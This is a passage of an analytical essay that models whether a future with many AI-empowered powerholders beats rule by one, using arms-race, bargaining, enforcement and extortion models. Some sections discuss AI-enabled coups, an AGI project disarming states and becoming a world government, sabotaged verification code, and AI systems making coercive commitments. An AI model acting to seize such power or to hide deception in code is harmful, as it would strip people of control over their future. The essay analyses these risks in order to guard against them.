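If p and q are also uncertain, as in the right-hand column of the earlier table, the best number of powerholders is about 20,000, which gives a value of about 0.34. Having a tenth as many or ten times as many loses only about an eighth of that value. But the value falls to 0.22 with a million powerholders, and to 0.02 with about 70 million, the same as with a single ruler. On these guesses, one ruler would be better than a democracy of billions, provided that any one citizen could destroy everything.

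### Whether one person could do it

Suppose there is a 10% chance that technology will ever let one person destroy everything. In the other 90% of cases, destroyers are harmless, and a large plural world with p and q at 1 in 10,000 is worth 0.50. Its expected value is therefore at least 0.45, even with billions of powerholders and no matter how common destroyers are. One ruler would be better than a very large number of powerholders only if the chance that a single person can destroy everything exceeded 99.98%, or 96% if p and q are uncertain.

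The assumption that a destroyer leaves nothing also matters. If a race by locusts wasted 99% of the resources, a large plural world would still have a value of at least 0.005. That is fifty times one ruler's value when p and q are 1 in 10,000, but only a quarter of one ruler's value when p and q are uncertain.

Forethought rates the destroyer model below its other models because it thinks unilateral destruction is unlikely. In the most plausible scenario it can think of, powerholders have spread across space, and one of them carries out the destruction before anybody notices. Forethought expects the others to foresee this danger and guard against it, for instance by refusing to let anyone leave the solar system without a verifiable commitment not to cause such destruction.

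This safeguard needs someone able to stop a departing ship, and commitments that still bind the travellers and their descendants long after they are out of reach. A destroyer might also act without leaving, although the neighbours would have a better chance of noticing. But the safeguard does not have to be perfect. If the checks missed one destroyer in a hundred, a rate of 1 in a million would fall to 1 in 100 million, and the number of powerholders at which a single ruler would be just as good would rise from about 8.5 million to about 850 million.

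The people who own the galaxies also need not be able to destroy them. A million people could hold shares in the distant galaxies while a joint authority controlled every launch and every dangerous experiment. The chance of finding a bodhisattva would then depend on the million owners, while the risk of a destroyer might depend on only a hundred people. At a destroyer rate of 1 in a million, this arrangement would keep practically all of the 0.50. The joint authority would have some of the powers of Bostrom's singleton, but its members would not decide how the owners use their galaxies.

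Seth Herd doubts that large numbers of people could keep the peace if they had AI that invents weapons. In effect, he claims that one person probably could destroy everything, or at least a great deal. If he is right, the choice is between one ruler and some form of joint control, since leaving everybody unchecked would be worse than either. A powerholder who threatens vacuum decay only to win concessions is a separate problem, because a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out.

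### Paying for what everyone wants a little

The bodhisattva model depends on most people being easygoing. Forethought also models a world in which most people can always use more resources and want incompatible things. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) defines a moral public good as something that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. People may care about it, but less than they care about their own projects, so nobody pays for it alone.

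Suppose each person values a unit of resources spent on their own project at 1 and a unit spent on the shared good at μ (mu), which is less than 1. A person who alone moves a unit from their own project to the shared good loses 1 − μ. But if N people all agree to do so, each gives up 1 and gets N·μ in return, so they break even when N is 1/μ and gain when N is larger. If μ is 0.001, a thousand people would break even, and five thousand would each get 5 for every unit they gave up.

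A single ruler with such preferences would never fund the shared good. An evaluator who cares only about that good would get nothing from the ruler but could get nearly everything from enough rivals who made the deal. The break-even loss would then be close to 1, even though everyone's values are linear.

Forethought guesses that μ lies between one in a million and 1, with each tenfold range equally likely. On that guess, a hundred people could fund a given shared good with probability one-third, ten thousand with probability two-thirds, and a million almost certainly. Forethought doubts that values of μ far below one in a million matter, because a person may be unable to tell an extremely weak preference from no preference, and because people who barely care about a good could probably make a better deal with a smaller group that shares one of their private aims.

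Those smaller deals could also become more attractive as numbers grow. In Forethought's example, ten people come from ten nations. Each values copies of themselves at 1 per unit, the glory of their nation at 0.8, and hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, at 0.11. If all ten fund hedonium, each gets 1.1, so they make the deal. With twenty people, two from each nation, Forethought expects each pair to fund national glory instead.

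The example's numbers don't support this. A pair would get 1.6 each from national glory, but all twenty would get 2.2 each from hedonium, so they should still prefer the larger deal if they can arrange it. The worry holds if the population grows unevenly. If ten more people join just one nation, its eleven members get 8.8 each from national glory and have no reason to fund anything else. The remaining nine would get only 0.99 each from funding hedonium together, slightly less than from copies of themselves, so the deal collapses. Whether powerholders will fund shared goods therefore depends on both their number and whether any faction is large enough to do better alone.

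Forethought thinks that shifting resources from private to shared aims would probably be good. That is plausible if mistakes in people's values mostly differ from person to person, but if most people share a mistake, a larger deal would only put more resources into it.

### Better reflection

Powerholders may also improve each other's values, since equals who disagree can challenge each other. Forethought thinks a lone ruler may lack honest critics, and so may a small group with one ideology, such as the officials of a single administration. It expects most of this benefit to come from moving from one powerholder to somewhere between ten and a hundred, or from one uniform group to several. For example, if an AI company's staff and a country's government both took part in a coup, they might reflect better together than either group would alone. This works only if the powerholders spend time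 together and don't retreat into separate circles of friends and flattering AIs.

A rare moral view may also contain an insight that the others would accept if somebody made the case for it. For example, most people might think that only conscious experience matters, while a few have noticed some other kind of good. A powerholder with the rarer view could use AI to develop the best version of it and try to persuade the rest. People without power could do the same in principle, but they might lack access to the most capable AI, fear offending those they depend on, or find that nobody takes them seriously.

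If such champions are very rare, their insights would probably arrive another way. Forethought imagines "superreflectors", powerholders who tell their AIs to build the strongest case for every known human value system and to invent millions of new ones. One superreflector would replace all the champions. Forethought guesses that between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 powerholders would be superreflectors, so adding powerholders helps until there are about ten thousand. Even at the lowest rate, ten thousand powerholders would have about a 63% chance of including at least one superreflector.

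This estimate depends on how curious an ordinary ruler would be. If Herd is right that nearly anyone who ruled for centuries with honest AI advice would keep examining their values, most single rulers would eventually reflect as a superreflector would. Extra powerholders would then add little to reflection, although they could still trade and fund shared goods.

### Ten thousand to a million, if they are different enough

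Forethought's range mostly marks where the benefits of adding powerholders level off. Without destroyers, a world of eight billion powerholders is about as good as one with a million, so these models give no reason to take power from anyone. A larger number is worse only in the destroyer model, which Forethought trusts less than the others. A million people is only about one in eight thousand of those now alive, and Forethought's best guess is that the true optimum lies above its range. The models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power, the bad character of many people who win it, and diminishing returns to resources. Forethought thinks including these would probably favour spreading power more widely.

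Because returns are logarithmic, the first few powerholders add the most value. With the uncertain rates and no destroyers, reducing the number from eight billion to a million loses almost no value. Reducing it to ten thousand loses about a quarter of the value, and reducing it to ten loses about four-fifths. Forethought concludes that preventing AI-enabled coups by small groups is especially important, compared with preventing more diffuse kinds of concentration such as growing wealth inequality.

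These estimates are probably too high for small groups, because the models treat every powerholder as an independent draw from humanity. Forethought considers this a major limitation. People who seize power together, such as employees of one AI company, are likely to know each other and have similar backgrounds. If a thousand such people fall into ten circles of a hundred, and everyone in a circle shares the same values, there are only ten independent draws. With p and q at 1 in 10,000, the future is then worth 0.001 instead of 0.09. Forethought thinks the problem is less serious when power passes to a broad class, such as the owners of capital.

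A like-minded group could also be unusually good. If each of those ten circles had a 1 in 100 chance of consisting of bodhisattvas, and the rate of rivals stayed at 1 in 10,000, the future would be worth about 0.10, as much as with a thousand random strangers. An evaluator would need some reason to think the group is that much better than everyone else, and the group's own opinion of itself would be poor evidence.

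## Arms spending as the source of the loss, and enforcement that reduces it

In Forethought's auction, the bodhisattvas buy distant galaxies, and nobody tries to take those galaxies afterwards. Where no authority protects property, owners have to protect it themselves, and what they spend on armies is part of the loss fraction λ. The basic model took λ as given, but we can instead work out how much a sensible power would spend on arms and compare that with the break-even loss λ*, which is 0.60 in the running example.

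### How much rivals spend on arms

The economist Gordon Tullock proposed the usual model in 1980 to study rent-seeking, in which people spend money to win a privilege such as a monopoly. It fits an arms race just as well. Suppose n equally strong powers compete for a prize worth 1, which here stands for everything they could own. Power i spends yᵢ on arms and gets this share of the prize:

pᵢ = yᵢʳ / (y₁ʳ + y₂ʳ + … + yₙʳ)

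The exponent r measures how decisive extra spending is. A power that spends twice as much as its only rival gets twice the rival's share if r is 1, four times that share if r is 2, and only about 15% more than the rival if r is 0.2.

A power with share p that spends y gains r·p(1 − p)/y from each extra unit of arms, so it stops adding arms when that gain falls to 1. Among equal powers p is 1/n, so each spends r(n − 1)/n². Together they spend n times as much, which gives the loss

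λ = r(n − 1)/n

Even though no power in this calculation is reckless or misinformed, two powers waste 50% of the prize and ten waste 90% when r = 1. When r = 0.2, two waste 10% and ten waste 18%.

| Decisiveness (r) | 2 powers | 3 powers | 10 powers | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
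| 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | no steady level | no steady level |

The formula holds only if r is at most n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two powers and about 1.11 for ten. Above that limit, each power would spend more on arms than its share of the prize is worth, so it would do better to spend nothing. But if all the others spent nothing, a power could win everything with a tiny army. No steady level of spending exists, therefore, and the powers have to vary theirs unpredictably. *The Incidence of Overdissipation in Rent Seeking Contests* shows that total spending never exceeds the prize on average, though it can in a single contest. If the highest spender always wins, the total exceeds the prize half the time with two competitors and 44% of the time with very many.

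Setting the loss equal to λ* gives a break-even decisiveness:

r* = λ*·n/(n − 1)

For λ* = 0.60, r* is 1.2 with two powers and 0.67 with ten. If r is below 0.6, the rivals do better than the single ruler however many there are. With an even chance of a good ruler, λ* is 0.15 and r* falls to 0.30 for two powers and 0.17 for ten.

Nobody knows r for the weapons of the distant future, but present-day cases suggest what affects it. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, notes that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's economic output but far more than a twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and can bombard Seoul. If a state with a twentieth of its neighbour's arms budget got a quarter as much as its neighbour of whatever they dispute, r would be about 0.46. A reliable shield against nuclear missiles would raise r, since a richer power could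 then use its wealth to conquer others.

The formula also assumes that the powers contest everything they own. If they contest only a fraction u, the loss is u·r(n − 1)/n. Ten powers with r = 1 that contest three-tenths of their territory, perhaps because the rest is too far away to attack, lose 27% instead of 90%.

The share pᵢ can also represent the probability of winning everything. Spending is the same, but the contest ends with one ruler, who bears the loss, so the formula gives the loss κ from a fight for sole power instead of the loss from living with rivals. Two equal contenders with r = 1 would destroy half of what the winner gets. In the running example, that cuts the ruler's expected value from 0.20 to 0.10 and raises λ* to 0.80.

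*Rent dissipation in simple Tullock contests* (Dickson et al., 2022) finds that waste also depends on how much the contestants value the prize, and that diminishing returns are crucial. Suppose each power values a share w of the prize at wᵃ, as people with satiable values might, and counts the cost of arms in the same units of value. The calculation above then gives a loss of a·r(n − 1)/n, as a fraction of the value they would otherwise enjoy. For ten powers with r = 1 and a = 0.5, that is 45%, half the loss when a = 1.

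### When rivalry turns into dominance

In Tullock's model, the powers fund their arms from a separate budget. Jack Hirshleifer's *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) instead models rivals who divide their own resources between fighting and production. Hirshleifer used "anarchy" to mean the absence of a higher authority, which can be a stable order. A later chapter version, *Anarchy and its breakdown* (2009), gives as examples international struggles over resources, gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago and elephant seals that fight over females.

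Hirshleifer found that such an order lasts only if fighting has strongly diminishing returns and every power's income exceeds the minimum it needs to survive. Otherwise it dissolves into a hierarchy or into "amorphy", in which nobody holds territory and everybody moves around consuming what they find, like fish in the open sea. *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken, 2006) reports that the order in Hirshleifer's model collapses abruptly once decisiveness passes a threshold greater than one.

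When conquered territory funds the next army, a lead in territory fades if decisiveness, r, is below one and grows if it is above one. Suppose two powers spend the same fraction of their resources on arms, and one holds 10% more territory than the other. If r is 0.8, the larger power wins only about 8% more territory than its rival in the next contest, so its lead shrinks. If r is 1.2, it wins about 12% more, and its lead grows each round until it owns everything.

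This feedback also makes rivals spend more before any collapse. If each army is a fixed fraction of the territory its owner ends up with, a power that spends twice as large a fraction as its rival gets 2^(r/(1−r)) times the territory, which is sixteen times as much at r = 0.8. Powers that maximise what they have left after paying for arms then lose

λ = r(n − 1)/(n − r)

With two powers and r = 0.5, the loss is a third, compared with a quarter in Tullock's contest. The break-even r for λ* = 0.60 falls from 1.2 to 0.75 with two powers, and to about 0.63 with ten. The change matters most for two powers, because this kind of rivalry breaks down before r reaches 1.2.

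Poverty can end the rivalry even when r is below one. Ten powers with r = 0.8 would lose about 78% of their resources to arms, leaving each with 2.2% of the original total. A power that needed 3% to feed its people and pay its guards would collapse.

If a multipolar world might collapse into rule by one power, its value should reflect that possibility. Suppose there is an even chance that one power eventually dominates, and that the fight destroys 30% of the winner's value, leaving 0.14 in the running example. If no power comes to dominate, the rivals can then lose only 48%, instead of 60%, before a ruler who took power without a fight would be better.

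Other theorists also expect power to concentrate. Papazyan (2026) models lineages that accumulate power, which raises their chances of winning conflicts over resources. The model finds that unchecked political competition in large societies generally leaves a few in control. Levine and Modica predict hegemony only where geography does not protect outsiders. By their count, the Roman Empire ruled the Mediterranean for 422 years, but no single state ruled India or post-Roman continental Europe except briefly. They attribute this difference to outsiders protected by strong geographical barriers. Interstellar distances might be even stronger barriers, unless an early leader reaches other stars before anyone else has settled them.

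Hausken treated the rivals as groups whose members each decide how much to contribute and found, contrary to Hirshleifer, that rivalry can last even when r is above one. A shock upsets the balance more easily as r rises, though. Free-riding weakens a group in war but also reduces waste. In Tullock's contest with r = 1, ten separate powers lose 90%. If they form two alliances of five and stop arming against their allies, the loss falls to 50% and their future is worth 0.25, slightly more than the single ruler's. If each member also pays for its own arms but receives only a fifth of what the alliance wins, it has a fifth of the incentive to arm, and the loss falls to 10%.

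These alliances need to keep the peace among their own members without a boss. Skaperdas (2011) doubts that self-governing groups can easily provide such security. He expects states run for their owners' profit to be more stable, but when there are several such owners, their contests for power use up everything that public security saves.

### Why a bargain might avoid the loss

Powers that waste half of what they own would all be better off if they agreed on the same division without the waste. Assadi summarises a similar argument about war, made by the political scientist James Fearon in 1995. Suppose two states agree that the first has a 60% chance of winning everything in dispute, and that war would cost each a tenth of its value. The first state expects 50% from fighting, and the second expects 30%. Any deal that gives the first between 50% and 70% leaves both better off than a war would.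 Fearon therefore asked why rational states ever fight.

One answer is that the two sides have different information. If the first state thinks it has a 75% chance of winning and the second thinks the first has only a 45% chance, the first will not accept less than 65% of what they are fighting over and the second will not concede more than 55%. They fight although both know that the war will destroy a fifth of it. They could avoid this by showing each other their evidence, but a leader's resolve is hard to prove, and other evidence is often useful to an enemy. For example, the United States might struggle to prove that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack without revealing how an enemy could prevent the retaliation.

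Another answer is that a state may be unable to commit to making no further demands. Suppose the first state gets its 60%, and armies depend on territory with r = 2. Its new territory gives it a 69% chance of winning a second war, so it demands 69%, and by the same reasoning it later demands 84% and then 96%. Expecting this, the second state may prefer to fight at once. With r = 1, the first state's chance of winning would stay at 60%, so it would have no stronger case for a second demand. In this example, high decisiveness makes dominance likely and also makes a peaceful division hard to trust.

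Some issues also seem impossible to divide, such as who will sit on a throne. Fearon replied that states could hold a lottery with the same odds as the war.

Peace alone would not remove the losses in Tullock's contest. *Economics of Conflict* (2006), an overview of the field, points out that powers use arms as a bargaining tool and a deterrent even if they never fight. Two states with r = 1 could settle every dispute by negotiation and still together spend half the prize on the armies that determine what each can demand. To save that half, they need a treaty that limits arms.

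### What verification and binding contracts would change

If these two states agree to spend no more than 5% of the prize each on arms, each keeps 45% of the prize after that spending, compared with 25% in an unlimited race. But a state that secretly raises its spending to about 17% gets 78% of the prize and keeps 60%, while its honest partner keeps 17%. Cheating therefore gains it about 15% of the prize. A stricter treaty increases the gain from cheating, because it takes less spending to overwhelm a smaller army. With a limit of 1% each, the gain is 32% of the prize.

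Assadi discusses a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that countries joining an environmental treaty should put large sums in escrow, which they lose if they break it, and suggests that peace treaties could work the same way. In the contest above, the treaty holds if the expected penalty, meaning the deposit multiplied by the chance of detection, is at least as large as the gain from cheating. Write z for that expected penalty as a share of the prize. The lowest arms spending that a treaty can sustain is then

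λ′ = 2(½ − √(z/2))²

| Expected penalty (z) | Arms spending that remains (λ′) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0 |

The first small penalties reduce the waste most. An expected penalty of 5% of the prize halves it. Reducing the waste to 5% takes an expected penalty of about 23%, which means a deposit of 47% of the prize if inspectors catch half of all cheats, or 26% if they catch nine in ten. Better verification thus lets the parties deposit less wealth with a third party. Detecting cheating early enough for the honest state to rearm would also reduce the gain from cheating.

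Assadi mentions several technologies that might help. Cryptographic methods could let a state prove one fact about its forces without revealing anything else, and reliable lie detectors could reveal a leader's resolve. Criminals already use decentralised escrow services, which might become reliable enough for states. Rivals might also jointly build "treaty bots", machines that would enforce an agreement even if the rivals later wanted to break it.

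Parties can trust a jointly built machine only as far as they can trust its code. In 2015 the Underhanded C Contest, which rewards harmless-looking programs that hide malicious behaviour, asked entrants to sabotage software for checking that dismantled warheads were real. The winning program let an object containing very little fissile material pass as a warhead. Some futurists expect AI systems to establish trust much more reliably by showing each other their code. Assadi doubts this, because a neural network may understand and control itself little better than people understand and control their own brains. He thinks it is too early to be very confident that technology will favour transparency over deception.

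### Losing value without a war

Competition can reduce the value of the future even if nobody fights and arms are cheap. Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition drives the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, and gives farming as a historical example. Early farmers ate worse and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win when the two fought over it. Over thousands of years, nearly everybody became a farmer or a farmer's subject without anyone having decided that this should happen.

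Digital minds that can copy and edit themselves could change much faster. If employers favour those that never tire, the minds might lose every trait that does not help them work. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, they might stop being conscious. Settlers in space might face similar pressure, because those who use resources only to make more settlers can outnumber those who also use them for other things. The political scientist Allan Dafoe coined the term "value erosion" for the loss that such competition could cause.

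An evaluator can add this loss to the cost of arms. If erosion removes a fraction ε (epsilon) of what arms spending leaves, then

λ = 1 − (1 − cost of arms)(1 − ε)

Ten powers with r = 0.2 lose 18% to arms, far below the break-even loss of 60%. They would reach 60% if erosion also removed 51% of the remaining value. If erosion removed 1% of the remaining value every thousand years, this would take about 71,000 years, a short time for a civilisation that settles galaxies. Low military budgets in a peaceful multipolar world are therefore only weak evidence that λ is small.

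Erosion might be milder than this. Assadi notes that the present world came largely from evolutionary processes and still contains many good things, but he sees no reason why what survives should match what is good. An evaluator may also like a future that nobody chose. Some theorists expect groups with demanding values to compete hard at first and act on those values once nobody can threaten them.

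Assadi considers three things that could stop the process: a world government, strong cooperation between independent powers, or a defensive advantage so large that a community can ignore its competitors. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands had such an advantage until ships could reach them. Someone who gives these an 80%, 70% and 60% chance of failing, each assuming the previous ones have failed, should put the chance of an evolutionary future at 34% or more, provided that nothing else could prevent it. Strong cooperation can work on a small scale. The fishers of Alanya in Turkey, for example, limited licences, drew lots for fishing spots, rotated through them daily and policed the system themselves.

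World government would not guarantee an escape either. Assadi points out that a government that lasted a million years before breaking up would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time the Earth has left. He also cites Robin Hanson's worry that a government without competitors would decay as old organisms and old software do.

### A common enforcer

Between unpoliced rivalry and a single ruler lies an arrangement in which independent powers keep their own territories and values but share one body that enforces limits on arms and punishes attacks. The enforcer lowers λ to some residual loss λ′, which includes its own cost. It also creates an office worth seizing. If x is the chance that one group captures the enforcer and becomes sole ruler, the arrangement is worth

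(1 − x)·m(1 − λ′) + x·s

With m = 0.5, s = 0.2, λ′ = 0.05 and x = 0.2, this is 0.38 + 0.04 = 0.42. An unpoliced world is worth less than that once λ exceeds 0.16, while a single ruler beats an unpoliced world only once λ exceeds 0.60. The loss at which enforcement becomes worthwhile is

λₑ = (1 − x)·λ′ + x·λ*

This is an average of the residual loss and the single ruler's break-even loss, weighted by the chance of a seizure.

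| Chance of seizure (x) | λ′ = 0.05 | λ′ = 0.2 | λ′ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

In Tullock's contest, a loss of 0.16 corresponds to an r of 0.32 with two powers and 0.18 with ten. Ten powers with r = 0.2 would therefore gain slightly from a common enforcer, while two powers with the same r would do better without one.

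If λ′ is below λ*, the arrangement also beats an immediate single ruler at every x below 1, since its worst outcome is that the powers end up with a ruler anyway. This assumes that whoever captures the enforcer is as good as the ruler the powers would otherwise have had, but a person who subverts a peacekeeping body may well be worse. If the usurper's future is worth zero, the arrangement still scores 0.38. With x at 0.2, starting with a single ruler would be as good only if the usurper's future were worth −0.9, almost as far below extinction as the best future is above it.

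The chance x covers the whole future, so even a small risk matters if it persists. A 0.1% chance of seizure per century adds up to 20% after about 22,000 years and eventually approaches certainty. A risk that starts at 10% in the first century and halves in each later one adds up to only about 19%, however long the arrangement lasts. An evaluator should therefore care more about whether the enforcer becomes harder to capture over time than about its safety in any one century.

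### Whether policing AI already makes someone the ruler

Seth Herd, who expects a secure ruler to behave well, doubts that anyone could police widely spread AI without becoming such a ruler. A firearm gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power, but an AI that can invent weapons and build better AI gives its owner power that grows, and Herd thinks that whoever strikes first may win. He doubts that defenders could prepare for every new weapon, from viruses tailored to particular people to asteroids steered at cities, so they would have to stop people from developing such weapons. That would require ever closer monitoring as factories and computers become smaller and spread underground, under water and into space. Herd concludes that the surveillance would have to cover everything, and that whoever ran it would hold the concentrated power that sharing AI widely was meant to prevent.

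In the terms used here, Herd argues that λ is close to 1 without an enforcer and x is close to 1 with one. This is a strong argument against leaving everyone unchecked, since a λ of 0.9 would make the unpoliced world worth only 0.05 in the running example. It is a weaker argument for starting with one ruler. If x were 1, the enforcer would be worth 0.2, the same as the ruler, and any lower x would make it better. Herd can answer that competition rewards the vicious, so the person who eventually captured the enforcer would be worse than someone who gained sole control of the first superintelligent AI. But with x at 0.8 and λ′ at 0.05, starting with one ruler would be better only if the usurper's future were worth less than about 0.13, compared with 0.20 for the early ruler's. Herd could also argue that λ′ would stay high, because a lone laboratory that the enforcer missed could destroy everything.

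The main question is whether anyone able to watch everyone must also be able to command everyone. Herd himself mentions a way to separate the two. Several parties could run the surveillance together, with encryption that prevents any of them from using it alone, and publicly verifiable AI systems could answer security questions while keeping everything else private. He hopes for something like this but thinks existing proposals are badly underdeveloped.

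Suppose five powers run the enforcer, and each has a 20% chance of coming under the control of someone who would abuse the enforcer. If any three of them can direct it, the chance that abusers control three or more is about 6%, assuming the five risks are independent. With λ′ at 0.05, λₑ falls from 0.16 to about 0.08. Requiring all five to agree would cut the chance of abuse to about one in three thousand, but then a single power could block action against its own weapons programme. The risks would be far from independent if all five powers used the same AI model, or if all their governments adopted the same ideology.

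The enforcer may also arise without a treaty. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work) might become a world government by default. The project has to decide whose instructions the AI will follow, and the obvious choice is its own governing board. If AI then improves quickly enough, the project could raise its own army, disarm other states without bloodshed and stop competitors from catching up. The likelihood of this depends on how fast, sustained and concentrated the improvement is, and Forethought says nobody currently knows that.

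Forethought's tentative proposals for such a project mostly serve to lower x. It prefers a group of governments to a private company, whose AI would by default obey its chief executive or board. If one member government turned authoritarian, the others could resist. It also wants the arrangement to expire after a set number of years, so that the members can design a permanent one with the help of better AI. Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, began with a similar interim agreement.

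Voting power should be fixed, because a country might otherwise seize control by creating millions of digital citizens. Forethought would also give countries different voting weights, since equal votes per country would give people in about a hundred smaller countries at least a hundred times as much say per person as Americans. But fixed weights could become badly disproportionate as populations change.

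A coalition of democracies would cover fewer values than a world democracy, and so might lower m. Forethought thinks this loss is small compared with the gain from replacing one ruler with a coalition that represents a hundred million people. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of rule by a strongman or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. A world democracy might therefore raise x.

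The countries outside the coalition face a severe form of Fearon's commitment problem. Once the project succeeds, they would have no way to enforce any promise it had made to them. Forethought fears that these countries might steal the AI, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack the project's facilities, so it proposes giving them large benefits and credible assurances of their sovereignty. Benefits can start before the project is finished, but a credible assurance needs something that will still bind the coalition after it has become stronger than everyone else, such as an AI that several outside governments have inspected and that refuses orders to attack them. Without such an assurance, part of λ would be incurred before the enforcer had prevented any conflict.

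## Executed threats and harms that outweigh goods

Threats can make the future worse than nothing, whereas arms races and wars destroy resources and so at worst leave nothing of value. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice demands some of Bob's resources and commits to mistreating large numbers of animals if he refuses. If he gives in, those resources go to uses he considers worthless. If he refuses and she keeps her word, the animals suffer. Either way, he will probably think the world would have been better without her.

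Suffering in a war is mostly a side effect of trying to win, whereas a threatener has a reason to look for the outcome the other side would find worst and the way to produce it with the fewest resources. Alice could also threaten to destroy something Bob values, or to stop producing it, but Forethought is less concerned about this because threatening a specific harm usually gives her more leverage for the same resources.

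When a victim of extortion pays, nobody carries out the harm, but resources move away from good uses, which lowers m. When a victim refuses and the threatener follows through, the harm itself counts separately against the value of the future. Forethought points out that people with the correct moral view may be less willing than others to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody carries out a threat. In the running example, m is 0.5 and the single ruler's expected overlap s is 0.2. If all the value in the rivals' future comes from such people and they lose 60% of their resources, m falls to 0.2 and the rivals do no better than the ruler.

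### What a small share of executed threats costs

A footnote in Forethought's essay gives the basic calculation. Suppose people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out the worst possible threats and use the rest perfectly. If harms and goods weigh equally, the future scores 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, a loss of two percentage points. If harms weigh 100 times as much, it scores 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is worse than extinction even though people use the other 99% perfectly.

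The harm weight, k, is the number of units of good needed to offset one unit of resources used for the worst harms. An evaluator may set k high because she thinks preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. But even someone who cares equally about both should use a k of 10 if producing agony takes a tenth of the resources needed to produce an equally intense joy.

If t is the share of resources that goes to executed threats, the rivals' future is worth

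m(1 − t) − k·t

Setting this equal to s gives the break-even share:

t* = (m − s) / (m + k)

With m = 0.5 and s = 0.2, the break-even share t* is 20% when k is 1, 2.9% when k is 10 and 0.3% when k is 100. If arms spending has already removed a fifth of the rivals' value, these figures fall to 14%, 1.9% and 0.2%. Executed threats remove a fraction t(1 + k/m) of breadth value. When k is 100, spending 1% of resources on them removes about twice the original value, so the loss fraction λ can exceed 1.

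When m is low, a smaller t is enough to make the rivals' future worse than extinction. If m is 0.075, the middle of Forethought's estimate for surviving futures, this happens once t reaches 7% at k = 1, 0.7% at k = 10 or 0.075% at k = 100. In their summary of the essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse add "a big caveat" to their optimism about the future's expected value, because it sets aside s-risks, the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. An evaluator with a high k therefore can't assume that the 5–10% estimate already accounts for the worst threats.

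### When extortion pays

*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* proposes three rough conditions for extortion to work well. In its example, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and Alice demands $1,000 from Bob, threatening to press a button that would destroy all his money and cost her $500. First, Alice must stand to gain more than she would lose by pressing the button ($1,000 against $500). Second, Bob's payment must be smaller than the extra amount he would lose by refusing ($1,000 against $9,000). Third, the button must hurt Bob much more than it hurts Alice ($10,000 against $500).

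Extortion becomes unattractive if any one of the conditions fails. If pressing the button cost Alice $5,000, she would risk more than she could gain by making the threat. If she demanded $9,000, Bob would have little to lose by refusing. The companion essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* also gives Bob a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it in reply, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500, more than the $1,000 she hoped to get.

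Under these conditions, a larger harm weight k lets a threatener demand more. Suppose carrying out a threat uses up a share c of all resources and harms a victim with linear values by k·c. The conditions then hold for any demand between c and k·c/2, a range that exists only if k is above 2. If k is 100, a threat that would use up 0.1% of all resources can support a demand for up to 5% of them.

For an evaluator who shares the victim's values, each such concession lowers the future's score by 0.05, and each refusal that ends in an executed threat lowers it by about 0.1. Six concessions or about three executed threats would eliminate the 0.3 gap between the rivals and the ruler. Extortionists therefore gain the most by threatening the people who most hate the worst harms. A high k can also lower m even if t stays at zero.

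An executed threat adds no harm that the evaluator would weight by k if it destroys only things she doesn't care about. If she doesn't care about shrines, for example, smashing them only wastes resources. People also have reason to threaten only those with something to give, so an evaluator whose values have no powerful supporters should expect a low m but few threats against what she cares about. If she expects a high m because her side will be rich, she should expect more of these threats.

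The companion essay suggests several defences. A coalition could punish anyone who makes threats, as criminal law does now. Condemning extortion in general, not just particular harms, would also protect people with unusual values, whose worst outcomes don't matter to anyone else. Threats against widely shared values are riskier to make, since more people will retaliate and the threatener may dislike the outcome too. Potential victims could also hide what they value, but then nobody would know what to offer them in a moral trade, so this defence lowers m as well as t.

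### Refusing threats and deflecting them

A threatener who knew that the victim would refuse would have no reason to make the threat, and a victim who knew that the threatener would follow through might give in. Executed threats, like wars in Fearon's account, therefore often come from misjudgement. Better prediction might not help, though. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, there is no clear solution even if both parties can read each other's source code, because the threatener might commit to following through, so that the victim gives in, or the victim might just as plausibly commit to refusing, so that the threatener gives up.

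The ability to make firm commitments can cause a clash. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a disputed resource. If verifying commitments takes time, both may bind their successors before either learns of the other's commitment. Each could promise to back down if the demands were incompatible, but might fear that the other would exploit this by demanding more. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that advanced AI could bring new kinds of coercion, such as threats to reveal secrets gathered by surveillance, but adds that AI systems might be better than people at avoiding needless escalation.

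A policy of refusing all threats would lower t if potential threateners knew about it in advance and believed it. In Bob's case, paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $10,000 if Alice always follows through, so refusal has to prevent more than nine in ten threats to be worthwhile. A policy that threateners don't believe would raise t.

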